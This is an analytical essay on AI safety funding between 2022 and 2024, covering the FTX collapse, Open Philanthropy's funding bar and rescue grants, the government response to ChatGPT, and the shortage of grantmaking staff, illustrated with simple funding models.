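The size of the collapse in funding depends heavily on whether Anthropic's funding round counts as AI safety funding. The round was about 18 times as large as the Future Fund's AI safety grants up to August. If it is counted, funding from FTX-related sources fell by over $600 million, and nothing Open Philanthropy did in 2023 could have made up the difference. But most of the money would have paid for the ordinary costs of an AI company, and Anthropic kept it when FTX failed, while the FTX estate became the owner of the shares.

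In autumn 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google up to $2 billion. The FTX estate then asked the bankruptcy court to approve a procedure for selling its Anthropic stake, citing "significant appreciation" in the shares, as ABI reported. It sold the stake in two rounds during 2024 for a total of about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying FTX's creditors and not to the Future Fund's grantees.

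### The pause and the stranded grantees

On 10 November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community, whose members look for the ways of helping that do the most good per dollar. Karnofsky expected many applicants to wait about a month, and thought Open Philanthropy would probably fund a lot of them within three months. He also promised core grantees money to prevent damaging disruptions to their work.

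The pause lasted only about seven weeks, until the new spending rule replaced it around the end of December. It probably affected the yearly figures mainly by delaying some grants from late 2022 into 2023, which makes 2022 look a little worse and 2023 a little better than they were.

The higher funding bar lasted much longer. Karnofsky attributed it to both FTX and the market, but the dates suggest that FTX forced the decision. Open Philanthropy's assets were already down about 40% by July 2022, when it raised its global health bar, but it raised its catastrophic-risk bar only after FTX collapsed.

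Open Philanthropy then invited applications from Future Fund grantees whose work fell within its catastrophic-risk areas. Grantees could apply if they had not received all of their promised money, or if they had received it and wanted to set it aside to return to FTX's creditors. The form was short and asked mainly for material they had already sent to the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy said it would judge them by the same standard as its other applicants and might turn down "a sizeable fraction", though it would take into account the value of letting people continue what they had started.

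One commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy should instead promise to cover any money that grantees had to give back. This might cost little if the estate sued few of them, and it would spare many people worry. Another replied that insurance attracts lawsuits, because it makes little sense to sue a graduate student who has no money but more sense if a wealthy foundation has agreed to pay. Open Philanthropy's staff said they did not expect to offer such a programme.

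Open Philanthropy let other donors giving at least six figures either contribute to its effort or take over particular kinds of applications, if the applicants agreed. Contributions would partly have replaced Open Philanthropy's own spending, since it would have funded many of the same projects anyway.

The total cost of the rescue is hard to find. Open Philanthropy recorded $753,162 for individuals who needed help changing careers, but it listed its grants to organisations separately. The rescue also took grantmakers' time, including some of Cotra's. Berger wrote that the applications led Open Philanthropy to strong opportunities across its catastrophic-risk portfolio. The Future Fund had in effect already found some of these projects for Open Philanthropy.

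### The money Open Philanthropy had expected

The Future Fund's grants in 2022 were small compared with what Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to give later. Berger wrote that before the collapse, Open Philanthropy had been predicting, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that it would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. Estimates of Bankman-Fried's fortune had at one point exceeded $22 billion, so Open Philanthropy must have assumed that he would give away nearly all of it, and perhaps that it would keep growing.

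The loss of FTX cut Open Philanthropy's estimate of all future philanthropic money for catastrophic risks by more than half. This means Open Philanthropy had expected FTX to give more than all other donors combined, including Open Philanthropy itself.

Berger combined this with the default assumption of logarithmic returns. If total funding falls by more than half, the next dollar does more than twice as much good, because projects that FTX would have paid for now need another funder. This argument gave Open Philanthropy a strong reason to move money to catastrophic risks, and it did not depend on anything Cotra or Davidson had written about AI.

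The strength of this reason depends on whether the lost funding is measured by a single year of grants or by decades of expected ones. Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $80 million to AI safety in 2023. Adding the Future Fund's $32 million from 2022 gives $112 million, so losing that $32 million raises marginal value by a factor of 112/80, or 1.4. Berger's factor of more than two came from money that FTX had not yet given.

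It also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If marginal value is proportional to 1/*F*^*e*, where *F* is total funding, halving *F* multiplies marginal value by 2^*e*. That factor is 2 if returns are logarithmic (*e* = 1), about 1.4 if *e* is 0.5, and 4 if *e* is 2. Berger also applied his argument to catastrophic risks as a whole. AI got a minority of the Future Fund's money, so the factor for AI safety alone could have been smaller.

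Readers of Karnofsky's November post disagreed about how Open Philanthropy should treat projects that had lost FTX funding. Some thought that it should not assume a project was good because FTX had funded it, and that the weakest projects should get perhaps three months of money to wind down. Another argued that the returns to new money should be unusually high, because the people, the ideas and the vetting already done were still there. He suggested asking the former Future Fund team which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about. Both arguments can be right, because the average project that lost FTX money could be worse than Open Philanthropy's usual grants while the best ones were much better than the last grant it would otherwise have made.

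Another objection is that expected funding should include money from donors who have not appeared yet. One commenter argued that if effective altruism kept producing billionaires, the movement could justify spending at the 2022 rate or faster despite the collapse. In autumn 2023, prediction markets gave an 86% chance that the movement would gain at least one new billionaire before 2027, although few people were trading in them. A funder who believed this would have lowered its estimate of future funding by less than Open Philanthropy did, and would have had less reason to change its plans.

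### The model after both shocks

In the model of one grant budget, the funder gives *k*/*b* − *f*, where *f* is what others give. The market crash had cut the funder's gift from 200 to nothing while others went on giving 200. If all of the others' money came from FTX, the collapse of FTX cuts *f* from 200 to 0.

| Situation | Bar | Others give | The funder gives | Field's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
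| Start | 1 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| The funder's assets halve | 2 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| The others' money also disappears | 2 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| The others' money disappears, assets unchanged | 1 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

The funder's gift returns from 0 to its starting level of 200. *k* stays the same throughout, so nobody in the model has changed their mind about AI. Someone who looked only at the funder's grants might conclude that little had happened, but the field's total has halved.

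The shocks cancel exactly only when the fall in the total the funder wants (here from 400 to 200) equals the money others used to give. The funder would have given 267 if the bar had risen to 1.5 instead of 2, and 133 if it had risen to 3.

The model gives the same result as Karnofsky's prediction that catastrophic-risk funding would be "flat or up in the coming years". His numbers allow a rough check on whether the projects FTX left without funding could alone have made up for the grants that fell below the new bar. If Open Philanthropy used to give 100 and 55 of that clears the bar, in line with his estimate, it needs another 45 to stay flat. If 55% of the FTX projects by value also cleared the bar, they would have to total about 82, or about four-fifths of Open Philanthropy's former giving.

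The FTX Foundation was roughly that large. Open Philanthropy recommended $650 million in 2022. If 30% of that went to catastrophic risks, the same share as in its earlier giving, the amount was about $195 million. The foundation's $160 million by September is 82% of that. Some of the foundation's money went to other causes, though, so Karnofsky's prediction probably also depended on the field continuing to grow, as he expected. Consistent with the prediction, Berger wrote of 2023 that grantmaking for catastrophic risks "hasn't increased much yet" and that the expansion that year had been more about staff.

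The model simplifies by treating the higher bar as the result of the market crash alone, whereas Karnofsky also thought that having more projects to choose between raised it. Suppose the funder must spend exactly 200 a year. At the start, with 200 from others, the field gets 400 and the bar is 1. If the others' money disappears, the field gets 200 and the next dollar does twice as much good, so the bar rises to 2 even though the funder's assets haven't fallen. Some of the rise in the real bar therefore came from FTX, and attributing all of it to Meta shares would count part of the FTX shock as a market shock.

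Greater worry about AI may partly explain Open Philanthropy's later plan to double its catastrophic-risk spending. But if spending starts flat and the pool of fundable projects keeps growing by 50% a year, spending can double in about 1.7 years with no change in the funding bar. Some of that growth could have come from people who read the forecasting reports and decided to work on AI safety, in which case the reports would have raised spending indirectly. The loss of FTX money is still enough to explain why Open Philanthropy's budget did not fall before the planned increase.

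### Spending on the strength of FTX's promises

FTX also affected other funders before it collapsed. The clearest case is Wytham Abbey, which Open Philanthropy helped Effective Ventures buy. The idea was that owning a venue for workshops, retreats and conferences would be cheaper and easier than renting private facilities each time. Berger wrote that when the proposal arrived, FTX's huge commitments had "lowered our own bar".

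This is the opposite of the effect in the model, where a funder gives less to a field when others give more. Both effects can happen at once. If FTX has already given to a field, the funder's next dollar there is less valuable, so the funder gives less. But if the funder expects FTX to give more in future, its own savings become less valuable, because FTX will probably pay for the good projects of 2030, and it has a reason to lower its bar and spend more now.

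For example, suppose a funder expects no other money and sets its bar at 1.25, at which it wants the field to have 320. It gives the full amount. Then a new donor gives 50 and promises much more, so the funder lowers its bar to 1. It now wants the field to have 400 and gives 350. The field's funding has risen by 80, with 50 from the new donor and 30 more from the old funder because of the promise. If the promise turns out to be worthless, both the 50 and the 30 are at risk.

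Effective Ventures had agreed in advance that Open Philanthropy could ask it to sell the abbey if the venue was not worth the money. When the request came, Effective Ventures planned to spend the proceeds on its running costs and other projects. Berger thought he had made a mistake by not objecting to the purchase. He had considered the risk to Open Philanthropy but missed the damage that the story of an "effective altruist castle" would do to other people and organisations. He wanted to keep making risky grants but set a higher bar for ones that could look extravagant.

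One purchase can't show how much of Open Philanthropy's 2022 spending depended on FTX, but it does show a second cause of that year's growth besides the maturing of the fields, which Berger had credited. Both were at work while Cotra was revising her timelines. Any estimate of how much the forecasts raised spending in 2022 should exclude the grants that Open Philanthropy made because it expected FTX to pay for the rest. Those grants also make 2022 a poor baseline, since they were a response to money that didn't exist.

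### A smaller total or a different payer?

By autumn 2023 there were clear signs of a funding shortage. Skoglund and Jona (2023) collected many of them in *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, though they warned that they had taken most of the numbers at face value. ("EA" is short for effective altruism.) The Long-Term Future Fund, where the Future Fund's smaller grantees would naturally turn, expected to be short by $450,000 a month for the next six months. That was about four-fifths of its average monthly spending in 2023, when it gave out about $6.7 million, or $560,000 a month. Two newer programmes, Lightspeed Grants and the Nonlinear Network, had received about 600 and 500 applications for small amounts of money. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, wrote that grantmakers had stopped complaining of too few good projects and now mostly lacked money.

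The Long-Term Future Fund's gap was only partly due to FTX. The fund and Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, were also trying to become more independent of each other. Open Philanthropy was switching from direct support to matching other donors' gifts, up to $3.5 million. Applications to the fund also rose that year.

Skoglund and Jona also cited an estimate by Stephen McAleese, based on adding up grants in the funders' databases, that the major funders linked to effective altruism would give AI safety about 30% less in 2023 than in 2022. They doubted the figure because it seemed to underestimate what Open Philanthropy would spend, but still thought a fall was likely.

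Other funders also appear to have replaced part of the money. Open Philanthropy funded some of the stranded grantees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $30 million to $42 million in 2023, up from about $18 million. If all of the increase had gone to AI safety, it would have replaced about 40% to 75% of the Future Fund's $32 million. But some of it went elsewhere, and Tallinn may have had other reasons to give more in the year after ChatGPT. Four new grantmaking programmes added $8.5 million to $9.7 million, but Skoglund and Jona couldn't tell how much of this was new money. Tallinn was also paying for part of Lightspeed Grants.

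Judging by these numbers, AI safety grants probably fell moderately from 2022 to 2023, by less than FTX had been giving. The loss was far larger relative to the plans of early 2022. If the Future Fund had spent its maximum of $1 billion a year and kept AI's share at 15%, AI safety would have received $150 million a year from it. No other funder came close to replacing that amount in 2023, and much of the field had planned on receiving it.

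Part of the gap remained even where money was available. Skoglund and Jona reported that Open Philanthropy's AI teams were short of staff rather than funds, so they could not evaluate every plausible grant. The Future Fund had passed that work to more than 100 regrantors, and this capacity was lost along with the money. In the model, the funder can replace FTX's 200 only if its staff limit is at least 200.

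The collapse also left AI safety more dependent on the judgement of Open Philanthropy. In the model, the funder pays for half of the field before the two shocks and all of it afterwards. The real change was smaller because Tallinn and others were still giving, but a researcher whom Open Philanthropy turned down in 2023 had fewer other funders to apply to than a year earlier. Any forecast by Cotra or Davidson that changed the minds of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers now affected a larger share of the field's money.

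## ChatGPT and the public reaction to it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, twenty days after the Future Fund's staff resigned. It led ministers, senators and newspaper readers to form opinions about AI and gave funders new reasons to think the subject mattered, but funders took much longer to change their budgets.

### From a chatbot to a summit

ChatGPT was free and could write essays, jokes and poems on request. The bank UBS estimated that it had 57 million users by the end of December, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). Hu (2023) reported for Reuters, in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, that it had 100 million monthly users by January, a level TikTok took about nine months to reach. The UBS figure relied on estimates of web traffic, and the software developer Simon Willison (2023) doubted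 it. He put more trust in a press report that cited two people with knowledge of the figures, who said ChatGPT had more than 30 million users, still a very large number for a product two months old.

OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Jaan Tallinn had co-founded, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter, which eventually had more than 31,000 signatories, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the labs refused. It also called for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research". No leading lab announced a pause.

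On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), a recent poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future.

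Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In November 2021, 37% said they were more concerned. The figure was 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and 52% by August 2023. So the launch itself hardly moved opinion, and the rise came during the months of GPT-4, the open letters and the news coverage. Someone worried about losing a job or being tricked by a fake video would also count as concerned, so the question measures pressure on politicians better than belief in catastrophe.

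The British government moved fastest. Its white paper on AI regulation, published in spring 2023, stressed innovation. Viscount Camrose, a minister responsible for AI, later acknowledged to a UK Parliament committee that the emphasis had then shifted towards safety. In April the government announced a £100 million taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute in November. It hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park the same week. HM Treasury's *FST letter on AI governance* records that 28 countries and the European Union signed a joint declaration on the risks at the summit.

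Michelle Donelan, the UK secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the foreword to her department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies training the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. In November, the Department of Commerce announced a U.S. AI Safety Institute, which had no budget of its own.

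### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy began reviewing the split between its portfolios around the time ChatGPT appeared. In March 2024 Berger explained the outcome of the review. He called the new prominence of AI "a more complicated consideration" than the fall in assets or the loss of FTX, and went through the three criteria Open Philanthropy uses to choose causes.

Mainstream news outlets now regularly discussed catastrophic risks from AI, so those risks were no longer as neglected by the press. But Berger still saw little philanthropic money from anyone else going towards reducing them, which left Open Philanthropy "as eager as ever to be involved". His view is mostly right if the value of the next grant depends on how much others have already spent on similar projects, because news coverage doesn't fund research. Attention can still replace some grants, however.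 A policy group that needed a funded outreach programme in 2021 to get a meeting with a senator's staff might have been invited to one in 2023.

Tractability had improved more clearly. Berger pointed to a "raft of legislation", high-level international meetings and the new safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. People in government would seriously consider a much wider range of policies than before. This argument applies mainly to policy grants, because political interest in AI does not make it easier to find out what is happening inside a neural network.

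Speaking only for himself, Berger said the breakthroughs of the previous two years had surprised him and led him to raise his estimates of how much AI would transform the world and how important it was to avoid bad outcomes. Some of his colleagues had been less surprised because they had already thought such breakthroughs highly likely.

He did not quantify any of this. He had said that the loss of FTX changed the value of the next dollar by a factor of more than two, and for the fall in assets he had described a mechanism that Open Philanthropy had already simulated. He weighed AI's new prominence by judgement, so outsiders can't tell whether it accounted for a tenth of the planned increase in spending or most of it.

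### Criticism of the funder

The same attention brought reporters to Open Philanthropy. In October 2023, Politico reported that it was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics quoted in the article thought the funding steered lawmakers towards speculative catastrophes and away from the harm AI was already doing. They also thought the rules the fellows favoured would protect the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. In December, Politico reported that RAND, a think tank that had received Open Philanthropy grants, had helped shape Biden's executive order on AI.

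Berger found the curiosity understandable and said it was good that people were asking hard questions. He defended Open Philanthropy by saying that its grantees disagreed with one another. It had funded both a paper which found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens and a RAND report which found that current models did not make a biological attack more likely. It had also funded researchers on both sides of the debate over American chip export controls.

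One of his examples concerns AI forecasting. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a grantee, had argued that growth in AI labs' spending on computing power was slowing and might soon flatten out. Researchers at Epoch, another grantee, expected spending to keep rising steeply. Cotra's forecasts depended heavily on how long that growth would last, so Open Philanthropy was funding people who disputed one of her main assumptions.

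This only partly answers the critics, who complained that one donor's priorities had set the subject of the debate. Grantees can disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and still all work on catastrophes. Open Philanthropy could do little about its influence except give less or find other donors, and Berger said it was helping more funders get involved.

A funder in this position has a reason to hold back regardless of a project's merits. Each new grant to a policy group makes the field look a little more like one billionaire's campaign, which can hurt groups he has never funded. Berger had seen this happen with Wytham Abbey.

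### The model when AI matters more

In the model of one grant budget, the funder wants total funding for the field to equal *k*/*b*, where *k* is the field's importance and *b* is the bar. After the market crash and the loss of FTX, *k* was still 400, the total was 200, and the funder paid all of it.

Suppose *k* doubles because the funder now expects more from AI and thinks that grants can achieve more. Since *k* is the value of a given proportional increase in the field's funding, both greater danger and better prospects for policy work raise it.

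| Situation | *k* | Bar | Others give | The funder wants to give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the market crash and the loss of FTX | 400 | 2 | 0 | 200 |
| *k* doubles | 800 | 2 | 0 | 400 |
| *k* doubles and others start to give | 800 | 2 | 100 | 300 |
| *k* doubles and each dollar has a cost in reputation of 0.5 | 800 | 2 | 0 | 320 |

The total the funder wants rises from 200 to 400, the field's starting level. In the third row, the funder cuts its gift by whatever new donors or governments put in. In the last row, the funder stops when the next dollar is worth the bar plus the cost of criticism, so it wants a total of 800/2.5, or 320. The cost of 0.5 is invented, and Berger did not indicate how large the real one was.

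The table doesn't show what doubled *k*. A chatbot or a persuasive report on AI timelines could have done it by making the field seem more important. Either way, the funder would want to raise giving from 200 to 400, so the spending totals alone can't show which was the cause.

The two causes may also have worked together, since a report moves more money when other events have already persuaded the funder that the field is important. Suppose that ChatGPT multiplied *k* by 1.6 and a report multiplied it by 1.25, so that the total the funder wanted doubled from 200 to 400. Without the report, the total would have been 320, so the report added 80. Without ChatGPT, the report would have raised the total from 200 to 250, adding only 50.

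But a funder could instead have learned the same thing from a report and from ChatGPT. If a report convinced a funder in 2021 of something that ChatGPT would have made obvious in 2023 anyway, the report raised spending only for those two years. Berger's remark about his less surprised colleagues fits this version fairly well, since they had spent years around Cotra's and Davidson's work and had less to learn from ChatGPT. Berger did change his mind, and new AI systems seem to have persuaded him where the reports had not.

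### Forecasts moved for the same reasons

Progress in AI also moved the forecasts of people outside Open Philanthropy. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. Its summer 2022 survey drew 738 responses from people who had published at either of two conferences, and its October 2023 survey drew 2,778 from people who had published in any of six venues.

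Both surveys asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave several dates or probabilities, and the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50% chance in 2060 in the 2022 survey and in 2047 in the 2023 survey, 13 years earlier. The date had hardly changed between 2016 and 2022.

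These numbers are rough. When AI Impacts asked about the full automation of all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same event, the 50% date was 2116 in the later survey, down from 2164 in the earlier one. Some of the change could also reflect the wider set of people invited. Still, both dates moved much earlier, and few of the thousands who answered are likely to have formed their views by reading Open Philanthropy's reports.

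ChatGPT and GPT-4 made researchers expect advanced AI sooner and also made donors and ministers more willing to fund safety, so they are part of the confounder, progress in AI. The survey gives some idea of how far the views of Open Philanthropy's staff might have shifted if the organisation had never commissioned a forecast.

Open Philanthropy's concern with AI was also older than the reports. Berger recalled in 2025 that Karnofsky had written in 2016 of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036. In 2020, after much more work, Cotra put the chance by 2036 at roughly 15%. Her first report confirmed, at least for that date, what the organisation's leadership had assumed since before GPT-2.

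Open Philanthropy, however, had some influence on the public reaction. The Center for AI Safety was one of its grantees, and Berger wrote that other grantees had contributed to the UK summit, the executive order and the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of American and Chinese scientists. He believed that without Open Philanthropy's earlier grants, fewer people with AI experience would have been ready to help and policymakers would have acted more slowly. Berger was assessing his own organization's work, but his claim is plausible because ministers needed advice from people who knew what to propose.

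The effect of the public reaction to ChatGPT is hard to separate fully from that of the forecasting reports. If Cotra's 2020 draft led to a 2021 grant that trained a policy expert, who then helped write a rule in 2023, part of the report's effect came through the wider range of policies that the public reaction made possible. An analyst who removed the whole reaction as an outside event would remove that part too. It is probably small, because Open Philanthropy had been making AI grants since 2015 and no chatbot release depended on them.

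### How quickly the money came

Open Philanthropy's AI grants did not surge in 2023, despite the publicity that followed ChatGPT. Its catastrophic-risk grants grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, with nearly all of that growth before ChatGPT, and then barely rose in 2023. The flat total could hide a shift from biosecurity to AI, but Skoglund and Jona counted only about $36 million in public AI grants from Open Philanthropy for January to July 2023. That put it on course for around $60 million that year, excluding field-building.

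Some of the delay was procedural. For much of 2023, Open Philanthropy was still deciding how to divide its money between the portfolios, and it put other plans on hold until that was settled. In March it was about to look for someone to run its work on lead poisoning, but it held off because the budgets weren't set. The launch took another six months.

Applicants responded more quickly. Skoglund and Jona reported that applicants to Lightspeed Grants in 2023 asked for around $150 million in total, from a programme that had $5 million to give. Many had probably lost FTX money or the prospect of it, so ChatGPT does not explain all of the demand. Interest in working on AI safety had also been growing for years. Very rough estimates put the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers at 20 in 2016 and 300 by September 2022.

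Most funding from new donors was still only predicted. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, guessed very roughly that it knew of an extra $20 million to $100 million for AI safety in 2024. A thinly traded prediction market gave a 45% chance that some new donor would put at least $50 million into reducing existential risks before the end of that year. Google pledged $20 million for research on "responsible AI", but Skoglund and Jona could not tell how much of it would go to safety in the sense that Open Philanthropy meant. By June 2024 a reader had urged them to include the Navigation Fund in any future overview, so some new money did arrive. Open Philanthropy's success with other donors that year was largely outside AI safety. Its first pooled fund raised $104 million to address lead poisoning.

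Governments promised more than the new philanthropists did. The table lists the main sums from Britain and the United States.

| Sum | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | Announced April 2023 | The UK taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute |
| £27.7 million | Spent in 2023–24 | The Bletchley Park summit |
| Up to $10 million | Congress, March 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute |
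| £8.5 million | Announced May 2024 | UK grants to outside safety researchers |
| £66 million a year | Current budget | The UK institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute |
| Up to £27 million | Being distributed in March 2026 | The Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK institute backs |

According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*, the £100 million was worth $126 million, more than ten times the American sum. It was also more than the roughly $80 million that the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2023. But it was a commitment, and the taskforce spent the summer recruiting, so it is unlikely to have spent most of the money by December. Some of the money was also not originally meant for safety. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* described a body that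 would speed up Britain's own capability in large AI models. The later promise to maintain 2024–25 funding levels for the rest of the decade depended on the institute showing that it still needed the money.

The clearest example of spending in 2023 is the two-day summit, which cost £27.7 million (about $35 million) according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom-of-information request. The British government spent slightly more on it than the Future Fund had given to AI safety in its eight months.

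American money came later and in smaller amounts. Senators asked for $10 million for the institute in January 2024 (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young Leads Effort to Ensure U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation*, 2024), and Congress approved up to that amount in March. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called it a down payment (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*). The institute's parent agency then requested another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, and the Federation of American Scientists (2024) urged Congress to provide all of it.

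Whether any of this money should count as *f*, the money from others, depends on what it bought. The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff and a yearly budget of about $83 million at the same exchange rate. If that spending replaced work Open Philanthropy would have funded, Open Philanthropy should have cut its own grants by a similar amount. But most of the early money paid for government employees and events, and a researcher who lost a Future Fund grant in November 2022 could not apply for a share of it. The first British programme for outside researchers, covered in Computing's *UK announces £8.5m grant 'to push boundaries of AI safety research'*, came eighteen months after ChatGPT. The larger Alignment Project, which Narayan described to Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came later still.

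Berger counted the institutes as evidence of tractability and did not treat their budgets as a reason to give less. That was reasonable in 2024, since an institute that tests models needs outsiders to develop the tests. The British and American governments now use some of the benchmarks that Open Philanthropy paid for. The argument weakens as the institutes begin to fund the same laboratories and non-profits as Open Philanthropy.

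Berger saw less political appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required developers to assess risks before deployment. A series of Senate forums on AI in 2023 produced no meaningful legislation. Opponents of regulation had organised, and France renamed its follow-up to the Bletchley summit the AI Action Summit and gave safety a minor role. Berger had not predicted such a strong reaction, and wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of it by overreaching. In the model, *k* would fall for policy grants even as the estimated importance of AI kept rising.

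In late 2023 Open Philanthropy asked for proposals to build better tests of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on their own, citing the "onslaught" of new models. It spent about $25 million on such tests in 2024, roughly half of what it committed to technical safety research that year. In this case new AI systems clearly led to more funding, but it took more than a year. Berger thought even the 2024 total was too low. He blamed the difficulty of hiring qualified senior people and disappointment with earlier technical grants, a view he thought Open Philanthropy had been slow to revise as the models improved.

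## AI governance hiring and the shortage of grantmakers

Open Philanthropy's trouble finding senior people for technical AI safety was part of a wider shortage. In 2023 its catastrophic-risk teams were turning down projects because nobody had time to look into them. Its leaders could make AI a higher priority within months, but they could only give more once they had staff to choose the grants.

### What a grant takes

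In its 2023 job adverts, Open Philanthropy described a grantmaker as someone who finds possible projects, judges whether they would advance the team's priorities at a reasonable cost and writes up the reasons for funding them. The grantmaker then holds check-in calls with grantees and advises on whether to renew their grants. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell, who joined the AI governance team in 2023, describes a second kind of grantmaking, in which the grantmaker generates new grants instead of waiting for proposals. This can mean spotting a gap and finding someone to start an organisation that fills it, which takes much longer per dollar granted.

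Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance sets out the steps for outside applicants. An applicant spends about an hour on a short expression of interest, and staff try to answer within three weeks. Promising applicants then spend two to six hours on a full proposal and wait up to three more weeks. A staff member starts to investigate the grant and settle a budget with the applicant only after both stages. A first grant is usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

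Three figures suggest that one grantmaker can give around $20 million a year. Ajeya Cotra, working almost alone, recommended roughly $25 million in technical AI safety grants between January and October 2023. Open Philanthropy's governance team had five people that autumn and aimed to give more than $100 million a year, or $20 million each. By early 2025 it had nine people and aimed to give over $150 million, or about $17 million each, according to an Open Philanthropy job advert. The governance figures were goals, but they are close to what Cotra managed.

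A grantmaker who gives out $20 million a year in grants averaging $1 million has to complete 20 investigations a year, on top of the follow-up work. A small grant can need nearly as much checking as a large one, so a busy team has a reason to avoid small grants. Coefficient Giving told governance applicants that projects under $200,000 a year should ideally find another funder. The FTX Future Fund's regrantors had specialised in grants of about that size.

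### Seven times the grants, twice the staff

Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk grants grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff choosing them only doubled. Berger cited both figures in his 2024 review as evidence that he had hired too slowly. He wrote that the teams therefore could not take advantage of all the opportunities that came with the new interest in AI.

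The figures also show that the same number of staff can handle much more grantmaking. Grants per member of programme staff rose at least 3.5-fold in three years. Some of the staff probably had time to spare in 2019, when Open Philanthropy was short of good projects. Grants may also have become larger, and some passed under the lower bar of the FTX years. In technical AI safety, Cotra likewise noted that giving was considerably higher in 2022 and 2023 than in the several years before, with fewer full-time staff.

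But moving more money per person lowers the quality of grantmaking. When Open Philanthropy (2023) announced its hiring round on the Effective Altruism Forum, it estimated that it was misallocating tens of millions of dollars in ways that more staff time could correct. In its example, if a grantmaker discovers that a $200,000 project would achieve nothing, when it had looked just good enough to fund, the funder gains as much as if it had received another $200,000.

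### One person in charge of technical grants

Much of the shortage on the technical side came from people leaving. According to *New roles on my team* (Cotra, 2023), Daniel Dewey ran the programme at first, and by 2020 or 2021 it had become a team of three under Nick Beckstead, with a fourth person working half-time. Dewey, Beckstead and their colleague Catherine Olsson all left in 2021, and by early 2022 Beckstead was running the FTX Future Fund. Karnofsky then handled the larger grants and Asya Bergal the smaller ones, until both moved to other work.

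Cotra took over in October or November 2022. She had been a researcher until then, best known for the biological anchors draft. FTX collapsed almost immediately, and she spent nearly all her time until late January 2023 on rescue grants for FTX's grantees. For the next nine months or so, she was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical AI safety. Her first programme associate, Max Nadeau, arrived in October 2023.

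She had not had time to open an application form or get to know the academics who might work on safety. She thought a good team would keep up relationships with roughly the most promising 5% to 30% of the people and groups in its field, and would seriously consider a large fraction of plausible applicants. Her team was "absolutely nowhere near" that. With more staff, she expected technical grants to at least double.

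Cotra's new job gave a forecaster direct control over grants, so her views about AI could now affect technical safety funding even if no one else read her report. That influence is hard to attribute to the report, though, because she might have held the same views and taken the same job without publishing it.

### The 2023 hiring round

Open Philanthropy listed the jobs on 29 September 2023 and added several more in October. There were over 20 posts in five teams:

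| Team | Staff in October 2023 | Posts listed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance and Policy | 5 | 3 |
| Technical AI Safety | 2 | 4 |
| Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness | 5 | 8 |
| Capacity Building, which brings people into these fields | 8 | 5 |
| Cause Prioritization, which compares possible uses of money | A few months old | 2 |

The governance team wanted to hire a generalist, a lead for its US policy advocacy work, and a specialist in technical means of governing AI, such as security features on chips that would help governments check who is training large models. It expected the advocacy lead to direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year. Generalists could also specialise, for example in Chinese AI, European policy, law or the safety rules that AI companies set for themselves. Besides turning down grants, the team's staff often had to decline requests to sit on boards and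 oversee projects because they had no time.

In Open Philanthropy's public question-and-answer session that October, several people asked why it had waited so long. Luke Muehlhauser, who had led AI governance grants since about 2019, answered that the team's strategy had been unclear and changing for a few years, and he had worried about hiring people for jobs that might soon disappear. He now thought this was a mistake and wished he had begun to expand the team by 2021 at the latest. By 2022 he had so much to do that he hired anyway, through unadvertised rounds that brought in Hazell, Alex Lawsen and Trevor Levin.

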